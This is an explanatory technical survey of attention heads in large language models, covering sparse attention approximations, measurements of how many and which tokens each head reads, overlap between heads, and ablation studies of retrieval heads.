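# Why attention heads in a language model read different tokens, and what that means for approximating attention

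## What an attention head does and how attention is approximated

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise. The usual design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed and tested on machine translation. Much of a transformer layer processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) notes.

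Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and a whole model has hundreds or thousands of them. A head scores the earlier tokens against the current one and returns an average of the information they hold, weighted by those scores. Some heads put most of their weight on a handful of tokens, some spread it over tens of thousands, and some rarely put much on anything before the last few sentences. Exact attention over a long text is slow, so approximations commonly skip most of the tokens, but skipping tokens in a way that preserves one head's output can badly distort another's.

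### Queries, keys and values

For the current token, a head computes a query vector q. Every token up to and including the current one also has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ in that head. All of these come from multiplying the token's own vector by matrices learned in training. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and the softmax function turns the results into weights:

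aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

The output is the weighted average of the values, o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key, because dot products grow with d and very large ones make the gradient nearly zero during training. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position before comparing them (rotary position embedding, or RoPE), so the score depends on the distance between tokens as well as their content.

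The weights are positive and sum to one, so each is a share of a fixed total, the attention mass. Because of the exponential, a token whose scaled score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. The weights range from flat, when the scores are close together, to peaked, when they differ widely. No weight is exactly zero, and a hundred thousand tiny weights can add up to a large share of the mass.

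The original transformer ran eight heads per layer, each 64 coordinates wide, then concatenated their outputs and multiplied the result by another matrix. Each head returns only one average, so using eight lets a layer average over eight different selections of tokens. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues examined the attention weights and remarked that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

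In that design, every head had its own keys and values. Modern models mostly use grouped-query attention instead, according to *HydraHead* (2026). Several query heads share one key-value head, so they apply different queries to the same keys. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted a large translation and summarisation model from separate heads to eight groups. Time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and the average score over seven tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Many approximation methods choose tokens once per key-value head, so the query heads that share it must use the same selection even when their attention weights are quite different.

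### Why long contexts are expensive

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache. In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In the second, called decode, it generates tokens one by one and compares each new token's query with every key in the cache.

Prefill takes a lot of computation because every token attends to every earlier one. A prompt of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion query-key comparisons in each head, and doubling the prompt quadruples that number. Decode needs only 100,000 comparisons per head for each new token, but the hardware has to fetch all those keys and values from memory every time. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies this loading as the main bottleneck of generation. *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues,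 2024) cites a measurement in which a GPU with 40 GB of memory could serve only one request to a Llama model at 128,000 tokens, and spent nearly half its decoding time on the cached keys and values. *DisSparse* (Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that at an average of 16,000 tokens, decode took about 78% of total inference time on a two-GPU system.

### Eight tokens, two heads

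When a head may read only some of the tokens, the usual procedure drops the rest and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Coverage is the attention mass that the kept tokens had before rescaling. Output error is the distance between the approximate output and the exact one. *vAttention* (Desai, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) divides this distance by the size of the exact output to get a relative error, and the example below does the same. To keep the arithmetic short, each value in the example is a single number, and both heads have the same values.

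| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight, peaked head | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight, flat head | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The exact output is 8.80 for the peaked head and 4.22 for the flat one. Tokens 2 and 5 carry the most weight in both heads, so a budget of two tokens keeps the same pair in each. In the peaked head the pair holds 0.94 of the total weight, and the rescaled output is (0.75 × 10 + 0.19 × 6) / 0.94 = 9.19, an error of 4%. In the flat head the pair holds only 0.29, and the rescaled output is (0.15 × 10 + 0.14 × 6) / 0.29 = 8.07, an error of 91%. No other pair would cover more of the flat head's weight, so raising the coverage requires a budget of more than two tokens.

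The error equals the missing mass multiplied by the gap between the average kept value and the average dropped value, so it depends on the values as well as on coverage. If the eight values had been nearly equal, the flat head could have lost 71% of its mass with little change in its output. A much cruder shortcut is to skip scoring and take the plain average of all eight values, which is 4.00. That is about 5% away from the flat head's output, but 55% away from the peaked head's.

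### Families of approximation

**Sliding window plus sink.** The simplest rule keeps the most recent tokens and drops everything older, but it fails badly on its own. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with a window of 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens (the "sink") and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well (5.60), so their content hardly mattered.

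Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when nothing in the context suits the query. The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is also unusually small, so weight placed there adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the first token, and so does almost nothing.

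Sinks are very common. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Barbero and colleagues found that it received almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. But sinks are not inevitable. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a learned gate to each head's output, and the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead have a learned term in the softmax denominator that takes up the surplus attention, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes.

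Sinks also inflate coverage figures. If the sink holds 80% of a head's mass, a selection that includes it and has 95% coverage captures only three quarters of the remaining mass. Reading only the sink and a window of recent tokens requires no scoring and keeps the number of tokens read constant, but it misses distant facts. In the example above, token 1 and the last three tokens together cover 4% of the peaked head's mass. Methods that permanently delete tokens from the cache run a similar risk, because a deleted token may be relevant to a later query.

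**Top-k** methods keep the k highest-scoring tokens for each query, wherever they are in the text. Finding these tokens exactly would require reading every key, so practical methods use a selector, a procedure that estimates the scores with less work. Researchers often test the idea with an oracle, which computes all the weights and then discards those outside the top k. The oracle saves no time, but it lets researchers separate the error caused by keeping few tokens from the error caused by a poor selector. *Kascade* (2025) reports that an oracle with 2.5% of the tokens matched full attention on a question-answering task for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that the top 256 tokens held 95% of the mass in almost all layers and heads, though a sink can account for much of that mass.

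**Top-p** selection keeps the smallest set of tokens whose weights add up to at least a fixed target p, so the number of tokens varies. With p = 0.9, the peaked head in the example reads two tokens and the flat head reads all eight, since seven cover only 0.89. The selector has to estimate the total mass as well as the ranking, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues keep a second copy of the keys in 4-bit precision for this purpose. Desai and colleagues object that when weights are nearly flat, top-p reads far more tokens than necessary, because a small random sample would estimate the average well.

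**Block selection.** Serving software stores the cache in blocks of perhaps 16 or 64 neighbouring tokens, and fetching whole blocks is faster than fetching scattered tokens. However, fetching a block for one important token means reading all the other tokens in it. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that block selection read about twice as many tokens to reach 95% coverage as an oracle that selected tokens individually.

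Selectors can also rank blocks incorrectly. Many score a block by the query's dot product with the average of its keys, which equals the average of the query's dot products with the individual keys. If one token in a block of 64 has a scaled score of 10 and the others have 0, the block's average is 0.16. It ranks below a block where every token scores 1, although it holds over a hundred times as much attention mass.

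**Hashing.** Locality-sensitive hashing gives each key a short random code, so that vectors pointing in similar directions are more likely to have matching codes. The selector hashes the query in the same way and compares codes without reading most of the full keys. *SOCKET* (Joshi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reads about 600 bits per token, compared with 2,048 bits for a full key of 128 16-bit numbers. Classical hashing records only whether two codes match, but *SOCKET* turns the comparison into a graded score and keeps the top k tokens. Chen and colleagues instead treat the matches as a random sample and correct each token's weight for its chance of selection. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) replaces random codes with the signs of the transformed key's own coordinates.

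Many early methods in these families assumed that one rule and one budget would suit every head. Nazaraliyev and colleagues explain that a fixed k lets software reserve memory and schedule work before a query arrives. But they also cite a measurement from *Double-P* (2026) in which a fixed budget missed the target attention mass in over 20% of heads. Nawrot and colleagues list several methods that instead vary the budget by layer or by head. Even that may be too coarse, because when Desai and colleagues compared top-k, random sampling and hashing at equal budgets, the best method changed from head to head and from query to query within the same head.

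### Needle tests and RULER

An error in one head's output may not change what the model writes, so researchers also measure accuracy on tasks. In a needle test, they hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it at the end. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of synthetic tasks based on this idea, with adjustable length. In the single-key task, a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" sits among unrelated essays, and the model has to return the number.

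The multi-key task adds sentences of the same form about other keys. In its hardest setting, which later papers label MK3, these look-alikes make up the entire text. The model Yi-34B, nearly perfect on the single-key task, dropped by about 40 points in this setting at 256,000 tokens.

Common-word extraction gives the model a long list of words and asks it to name the ten that occur more often than the rest. The evidence is spread over the whole list, so no small set of tokens contains the answer. A related task, frequent-word extraction, asks for the top three words from a more skewed distribution. Chen and colleagues showed that exact top-k attention, which has no selector error, preserved accuracy on single-key and multi-key needles but degraded severely on word extraction. A method therefore needs both kinds of test, because a good needle score is weak evidence of how well it handles heads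 with flat weights. Hsieh and colleagues caution that they could not verify how well RULER's tasks stand in for realistic ones.

### Three ways heads can differ

Heads differ most obviously in how many tokens they need, which a budget addresses directly. They can also differ in which tokens they need. Two heads may each need fifty tokens, with one head's all in the last paragraph and the other's scattered through a book. A short window would then cover the first head's tokens but miss most of the second's, even though their budgets are equal.

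Finally, heads differ in how easily a selector can find the tokens they need without reading every key. Chen and colleagues observed that queries and keys, except for the sink's key, usually point in nearly opposite directions, which makes ordinary nearest-neighbour search ineffective. In one case they cite, a standard search index had to read more than 30% of the keys to recover the exact top k. Selection can be hard even for a head that needs very few tokens. In *Lost in a Few Heads*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found heads in released models where one token was decisive and the budget had ample room for its block, but averaging the block's keys diluted that token's key so much that the selector left the block out.

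## Measurements of how many tokens each head reads, and which

No attention weight is exactly zero, so any count of the tokens a head reads needs a cutoff. The usual cutoff is a share of the total attention mass, such as 90%. The count can change with the head, the query and the length of the context. A study that varies only one of these can easily give the impression that the count doesn't depend on the others.

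### Token counts in individual heads

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, measured heads in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a programming model with 1,536 query heads. They first looked for retrieval heads, which attend to relevant text far back in the context. They put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and scored each head by the attention mass that the later copy gave to the earlier one. Most heads scored low. The researchers classified the 210 highest-scoring heads, about 14% of the total, as retrieval heads. Almost all the high-scoring heads were in the second half of the model's layers.

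For three of the retrieval heads, they reported how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the mass:

| Retrieval head | 32K context | 64K context | 128K context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

At a context length of 64K, the layer-24 head needs nearly 1,200 times as many tokens as the layer-43 head. Both passed the same retrieval test, so we can infer from the label "retrieval head" where a head can attend, but almost nothing about how many tokens it needs. When the context grows fourfold, from 32K to 128K, the number of tokens needed stays in the tens for the layer-43 head, roughly doubles for the layer-2 head and nearly triples for the layer-24 head.

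The order of the heads is the same at every length, and Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that concentration is an intrinsic property of a head. Three heads are weak evidence for that. Even the closest pair differs by a factor of more than two at every length, so the order could stay the same even if each head's count varied considerably from text to text.

A poor ranking of the tokens also raises the counts, making a head look more diffuse than it is. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained small selectors to estimate the weights of the layer-24 head. At 64K, a selector that compares 16 numbers per token kept 25,725 tokens to reach the target, while one that compares four numbers kept 45,280.

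Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *S-HPLB*, measured how much attention mass each head's top 4,096 tokens held in Llama-3.1-8B on a 32,000-token book passage. The amount differed greatly between heads, even though this budget is an eighth of the context. The number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the mass also varied strongly within a layer. When they gave the 32 heads of one layer budgets matched to these needs and split the heads evenly over four GPUs, the busiest GPU's load reached 2.78 times the average, so its eight heads held about 70% of the layer's whole budget.

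Liu and colleagues repeated the 90% measurement at several context lengths and on classification, generation and reasoning tasks, and found that the share of the context each head needed changed little. If that share were constant, software could set each head's budget once, in advance. But the counts from Qwen3-Coder fit a constant share only loosely. The layer-24 head needed about 42% of the context at 32K and 30% at 128K. For the layer-2 head, multiplying the 32K count by four gives 18,160 tokens at 128K, almost twice the number it needed.

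Yang and Li (2026) extrapolated much further in *Beyond Sparse Weights*. They fitted a curve to the ranked attention scores at 4,000 tokens and used it to predict the count for 128,000 tokens, but the prediction was off by a factor of more than 1.5. So a profile from short texts may rank the heads correctly and still give them budgets of the wrong size.

### One head, different queries

Zhou and colleagues also found that the number of tokens that hold most of a single retrieval head's attention weight changes with the query. When the current token was the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, the head spread its weight over many related earlier tokens, and it took about 8,000 of them to cover 90% of the weight. On a needle query, two tokens held 96.6% of the weight.

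Their breakdown for one context of 35,483 tokens illustrates how long the tail can be:

| Highest-weighted tokens kept | Attention mass covered |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 64.2% |
| 4,096 | 77.6% |
| 8,504 | 90.0% |
| 16,384 | 93.8% |

Going from 8,504 tokens to 16,384 adds less than four points. The other 19,099 tokens share the last 6.2% between them.

The average number of tokens read per head also varies with the task. In layer 25, Zhou and colleagues' sparse version of the model kept an average of 469 tokens per retrieval head on single-key needle tests at 32K. On multi-key tests, where look-alikes surround the target, it kept 2,462. At 64K, the averages were 1,127 on single-key tests and 3,316 on multi-key tests.

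These results are compatible with the stable order of heads. That order comes from comparing several heads at each context length, whereas the "Galápagos" example follows one head across inputs. A head can have a typical level of concentration and still vary widely around it, plausibly because it responds to a certain kind of match and texts differ in how many matches they contain. A passage about islands contains many tokens related to "Galápagos", while a needle test has a single fact to find.

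The number of tokens read differed by a factor of about 1,200 between the two heads at 64K, and by a factor of about 4,000 between the two queries. Both pairs were chosen as extreme examples, so they don't show whether the head or the query makes more difference on ordinary text. Determining that would require counts for every head over many queries.

Zhou and colleagues also call head behaviour "largely input-agnostic", referring to the retrieval score. The score always uses the same kind of query, a token inside a repeated passage, so it can be stable across documents even if the same heads behave quite differently on other queries.

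### Fixed head types and counts of large weights

*MInference* (2024), a method for speeding up prefill, sorts heads by the shape of their attention maps, using an offline search to assign each head one of three patterns. Some heads read the first tokens plus a local window. Others follow a "vertical-slash" pattern, in which all later positions attend to certain tokens, and each position also attends to tokens at certain fixed distances. The rest read scattered blocks. Each head's pattern stays fixed, but the method chooses the particular tokens or blocks for each input. *FlexPrefill* (2025) chooses the pattern for each input as well.

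Yang and Li grouped the heads of five language models by these types and counted the weights in each head that were above a tenth of its largest weight. Heads that concentrate on the sink or on a few tokens typically had one to seven such weights. In Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the denser heads had 12 to 19 at the longest contexts. The count grew more slowly than the context length in 96% to almost 100% of the heads they could test, depending on the model.

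The count of a dozen large weights is compatible with the thousands of tokens in the tables above, because the two numbers measure different things. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.05 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.95 equally. Only one weight is large by this definition, yet 90% coverage takes about 89,500 tokens. Yang and Li also point out that a count of large weights shows how many peaks a head has, but the mass may lie on other tokens.

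Coverage figures pooled across heads can also mislead. *HeteroCache* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from *MInference* in which 4,000 of 128,000 tokens, about 3% of the context, held 96.4% of the total attention weight. The layer-24 head in Qwen3-Coder needed 30% of its context to reach a lower coverage target. The models differ, but a pooled figure could hide such a head in any model where most heads are peaked or give most of their weight to the sink.

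### Do heads in a layer read the same tokens?

Heads that need equally many tokens could still need different ones, and recent papers disagree about how much the tokens overlap. In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on a single-needle task with 8,000 tokens. They took the 1,024 tokens that one head weighted most and added up the attention mass that another head gave them. This mass was low in the first layer, where attention is spread thinly, and very high in the others. They also ranked the tokens by their average weight over all heads, and this shared ranking captured an individual head's mass almost as well as the head's own ranking. *ProxyAttn*'s results suggest that heads rank tokens similarly and differ mainly in how many they read.

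Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Less Is More*, writing that "importance in reasoning is a global property, not a head-local one". They had Qwen3-8B work on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compared the top 4,096 tokens of each of the 32 heads in layer 4 at the 20,000th decoding step. The sets overlapped substantially, both among heads that share keys and across the whole layer. The researchers report similar overlap in other layers and at other steps.

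*Step-dLLM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many passes. Each token in such a model can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. For the same query token, different heads attended to substantially different positions. Some heads focused on a narrow region, some spread their weight widely, and some emphasised entirely different tokens. Wang and colleagues also find that heads differ in how concentrated their attention is, so the two papers disagree only about which positions the heads attend to.

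If two heads each picked k of n tokens at random, they would share k/n of their picks on average. The sets in these studies are large enough for this chance overlap to matter. The table includes Shi and colleagues' measurement of overlap on encyclopedia text.

| Measurement | Context | Tokens compared | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Needle task, 8K | 1,024 | 12.5% |
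| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematical reasoning, 20K | 4,096 | 20% |
| Shi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Wikipedia, 10K | 1,000 | 10% |

Nearly all heads give high weight to the first token (an attention sink) and the most recent ones, which raises the baseline much further. Suppose one head in an 8,192-token context gives 60% of its mass to the first token, 20% to the latest 256 tokens and 20% evenly to the rest. Another head's top 1,024 tokens are the first token, the same 256 recent ones and 767 others chosen at random. Those 1,024 tokens capture about 82% of the first head's mass, even though the two heads share no preference among the remaining tokens.

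Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their measurement without the sink tokens and rescaling the remaining weights. They still found substantial overlap. But in the imaginary case, the same correction only lowers the figure to 55%, because both sets still contain the recent tokens. A stricter control would remove those too.

A similar estimate is possible for the reasoning experiment. The method that Yang and colleagues propose reserves a quarter of its budget for recent tokens, so suppose that every head's top 4,096 includes the same 1,024 recent tokens and that the other 3,072 are random. Two heads would then share 37% of their tokens. But random picks would almost never put the same older token in all 32 heads' sets. The regions of heavy overlap across all heads that Yang and colleagues mark therefore reflect real agreement wherever they lie outside the recent text.

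Set size may explain more of the dispute than the baseline does. Suppose two heads each give almost all their weight to ten tokens, with none in common, and each ranks the other's ten at around 500th. Their top-ten sets don't overlap, but each head's top 1,024 captures nearly all of the other's mass. The larger comparison tests whether one large selection could serve both heads, while the smaller one tests whether they give most of their weight to the same tokens. Zeng and colleagues compared whole attention patterns, in which the largest weights stand out, so their result is closer to the top-ten case. Comparing sets of 4,096 by counting shared tokens instead of mass creates a further problem. If a head needs only 21 tokens, its set includes over 4,000 others, and agreement on those has almost no effect on its output.

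How much heads agree may depend on the task and the model. A single-needle text has one relevant place in it, so heads that attend beyond the sink and the recent text are likely to attend to that place. A long derivation contains intermediate results that many later steps reuse. Both tasks may produce more agreement than a contract in which different clauses matter for different reasons. In a diffusion model, attention runs in both directions, so the latest tokens are less privileged, which would reduce the overlap between heads. This last explanation is a guess, since nobody in the dispute applied the same measure to both kinds of model.

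A more practical test is to make the heads share one ranking of tokens and see whether the model still answers correctly. Wang and colleagues averaged the queries and keys of several heads into a "proxy head" and used its scores to rank blocks of tokens for all of them, while each head kept its own budget. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, one proxy was enough for all 32 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four, but it has only four key-value heads, so four proxies means one for each, and the result is no evidence that heads with different keys agree. The Llama result is stronger evidence, though the budgets were large. Across RULER's context lengths, the setting whose average score came closest to full attention's still computed about a fifth of the attention.

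An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that heads in the same layer select different tokens. They selected tokens in layer 2 only and reused the selection in later layers. Pooling all heads' selections preserved much more attention mass than keeping a separate selection for each head. If the heads in layer 2 had all selected the same tokens, the two methods would have given identical selections. Part of the difference may come from the recent tokens that the pooled method sets aside. The rest suggests that some tokens are useful to many heads throughout the model, and that pooling finds more of them than any single head does.

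A shared ranking therefore seems safe when each head can read thousands of tokens, but these measurements give little support for using one when each head can read only a few dozen.

### Focus that moves during generation

The best selection of tokens for one query may not be the best for later ones. Shi and colleagues built a calibration set of 50 Wikipedia texts, each cut to 10,000 tokens, and tracked which tokens the heads in Llama-3.1-8B attended to most as the model generated 100 more. After averaging the attention weights over neighbouring tokens and over the query heads that share a key-value head, they compared each head's top 1,000 tokens at each step with its top 1,000 at the end of the prompt. Some heads kept most of their original set throughout, while others quickly lost much of it. They call a head stable if its median overlap with the original set is at least one half, and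 shifting otherwise.

A sliding window can't account for the shifting heads. A head that always read the latest 1,000 tokens would still share 900 of them with its starting set after 100 steps, so it would count as very stable. A shifting head may instead be moving between older parts of the text, or its weights may be so flat that tiny changes reshuffle the ranking. Overlap alone can't distinguish these two cases. A selector has to follow a moving peak closely, but in a flat head it may matter little which of many similarly weighted tokens it picks.

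The number of tokens a head needs can stay stable while the tokens themselves drift, since a head can need 500 tokens at every step but a different 500 each time. Drift is also compatible with the claim by Yang and colleagues that important tokens stay the same over long stretches of reasoning. Their method pools the selections of all heads, and the pooled set can stay much the same even as individual heads' selections change.

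Zeng and colleagues saw more abrupt changes in diffusion models, where a query's attention pattern stayed similar for several passes and then jumped. In the example they measured, the largest jump came at the pass in which the model replaced the query's mask with an actual token. That replacement changes the query vector, which fits the finding from Qwen3-Coder that what a head reads depends heavily on the query.

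### Redundancy within a layer

Shi and colleagues also compared each head with its best match among the other heads in its layer. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the great majority of heads shared at least half of their top tokens with their best match. Half is five times the overlap expected by chance. However, two heads would also share half if they had about 470 sink and recent tokens in common and chose the other 530 at random.

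Shi and colleagues' comparison between layers is a better control. Heads in different layers also favour the sink and recent text, so those tokens should raise the overlap between layers as well as within them. The overlap was still much higher within layers, which suggests agreement specific to the layer. This is plausible because all heads in a layer compute their queries and keys from the same token vectors. However, the difference could be inflated if some layers have more heads that read recent text, or if the within-layer average includes each head's perfect match with itself, which the stated definition doesn't exclude.

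Shi and colleagues repeated the procedure on three tasks at 128,000 tokens to check whether these groupings hold for other texts. More than 80% of the heads labelled redundant this time had also been labelled redundant before. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if about 80% of all heads were labelled redundant the first time, random labels in the same proportion would agree about as often.

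*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up redundancy in the heads' vectors instead of their selected tokens, and concerns how well a linear combination of other heads' vectors predicts a head's own. Such a relation wouldn't by itself make two heads read the same tokens. Suppose the keys of head B are a fixed linear transformation of the keys of head A, so that k_B = M k_A for some matrix M. The score that head B gives a token is then

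q_B · k_B = q_B · (M k_A) = (Mᵀ q_B) · k_A

Head B behaves like an additional query on head A's keys, as when two query heads share a key-value head. The two can still select completely different tokens, because the query determines which keys score highest. So a model could store redundant keys and its heads could still select different tokens.

Approximate prediction is also less accurate for weights than for vectors. An error of 1 in a scaled score multiplies a token's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. So even if the predicted keys closely match the actual ones, the top tokens may be ranked in the wrong order.

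### What attention maps cannot show about function

Two heads with identical attention maps can contribute differently to the layer's output. Heads with separate values can extract different information from the same token. Even when heads share values, as in grouped-query attention, the output matrix applies different weights to each head's output. High overlap therefore suggests that heads could share a selection of tokens, but not that the model could do without one of them.

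A small token count is ambiguous too. The counts for Qwen3-Coder include the sink, so a head could reach 90% coverage with a handful of tokens either because those tokens closely match the query or because nothing matched and nearly all the attention went to the first token. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does both, depending on the previous token. The count could be the same in both cases, even though the head may determine the next word in the first and contributes almost nothing in the second.

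A head's attention on one task doesn't show which other tasks depend on that head. Zhou and colleagues ranked heads with a repeated-passage test, let the top 15% read the whole context, and restricted the rest to four sink tokens and the most recent 8,192 tokens. After brief retraining, the model scored 88.2 on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. With only the top 10% reading the whole context, the score fell to 79.3. Accuracy on multi-key needles, a task much closer to the repeated-passage test, fell only from 98.8 to 97.4.

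## Ablation experiments on the heads that retrieve

Attention weights show which tokens a head reads, but not whether the rest of the model uses what the head returns. Researchers test this by ablation, disabling some heads and measuring what the model can no longer do. Two early studies found many heads expendable. According to *HydraHead*, Voita and colleagues (2019) identified heads that specialised in position, syntax or rare words, and could prune most of the others with negligible loss of quality. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found that a small fraction of heads accounted for most of a model's ability on many tasks. Both studies predate long-context models, so neither could test whether the expendable heads help a model find a fact 50,000 tokens back.

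### Heads that copy from the context

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used needle tests to look for such heads, examining every head at each token of the answer. A head counts as copying a token if the head's largest attention weight is on that token in the needle while the model is generating the same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

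The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles with 20 context lengths and ten positions in the text. They classified a head as a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads in each model met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The scoring is strict, because a head that gives 30% of its attention to the right token and 31% to the attention sink gets no credit.

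They then masked the highest-scoring heads and ran needle tests with new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. Without its strongest retrieval heads, a model returned part of the needle. For example, it answered that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich but left out that this should be in Dolores Park. With more heads masked, it gave fluent answers that had nothing to do with the needle.

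Masking also reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. On reasoning benchmarks, masking made little difference when the model answered immediately but a large difference when it wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues suggest that immediate answers come mostly from knowledge stored outside the attention layers, whereas a model writing out its reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps.

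Models derived from the same base model kept the same retrieval heads. Head scores in a base model and its variants correlated above 0.8, whether the variant came from chat training, training on longer texts or conversion to a mixture of experts. Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,000 tokens, already had the heads that its 80,000-token version uses. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is less informative because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two families could have the same kinds of heads and still show no correlation.

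### Heads that find a passage without copying it

The copying test misses heads that help a model find the right passage without attending to the exact word it is about to write. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question instead of from the answer. For a question q and a set of relevant passages D, a head's score is

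QRscore = (1/|q|) Σ_{t in q} Σ_{s in D} a(t→s)

where a(t→s) is the attention weight that question token t gives to passage token s, and |q| is the number of question tokens. The score is the average attention mass that the question gives to the relevant passages. Computing it requires labels for those passages but no generated answer.

Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to rank the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Masking the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, almost eliminated the model's ability to retrieve needles. Masking the 32 heads that rank highest on Wu and colleagues' score had a much smaller effect, even though that score comes from needle tests.

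The two sets of 32 heads had eight in common. Zhang and colleagues take this small overlap as a sign that the sets have distinct roles, but two random sets of 32 from 1,024 heads would share only one on average. When each set was extended to the top 64 heads, they shared 32, against four expected by chance. The rankings are clearly related, and they may differ partly because the heads act at different times. A query-focused head attends to the passage while the model reads the question, and heads that copy the answer later may depend on the information it retrieved. Masking a whole group can't show whether they do.

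The selected heads are also useful without any masking. When Zhang and colleagues ranked passages of chat history by the attention of 16 query-focused heads, the top ten contained 91.8% of the relevant passages. A similar method that used every head in Llama-3.1-8B found 85.3%.

Both scores still measure only where a head reads. Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who lives in Paris. A head can help by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and adding information that favours the answer "Yuki". Another head might attend to the same words more strongly and add nothing relevant. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, proposed a score called LOCOS to distinguish such heads. It measures how much the information that a head takes from token j raises the model's score for the correct answer:

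φⱼ = aⱼ (u · W_O vⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector, W_O is the head's part of the output matrix, and u is the direction in the model's final vector that favours the answer token. In Gema and colleagues' illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes almost nothing to the answer, while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts those from the rest of the text, after adjusting for length, so a head that favours the answer regardless of what it reads gets a low score.

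The researchers tested this on NoLiMa, a needle benchmark whose questions need not share any words with the needle. They replaced a head's query vector with its average query instead of setting the head's output to zero. The head still produces an output, but its query no longer depends on the current token. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on 800 new examples. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one.

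| 50 heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Highest copying score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Highest copying score on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Most attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Highest LOCOS score | 0.000 |

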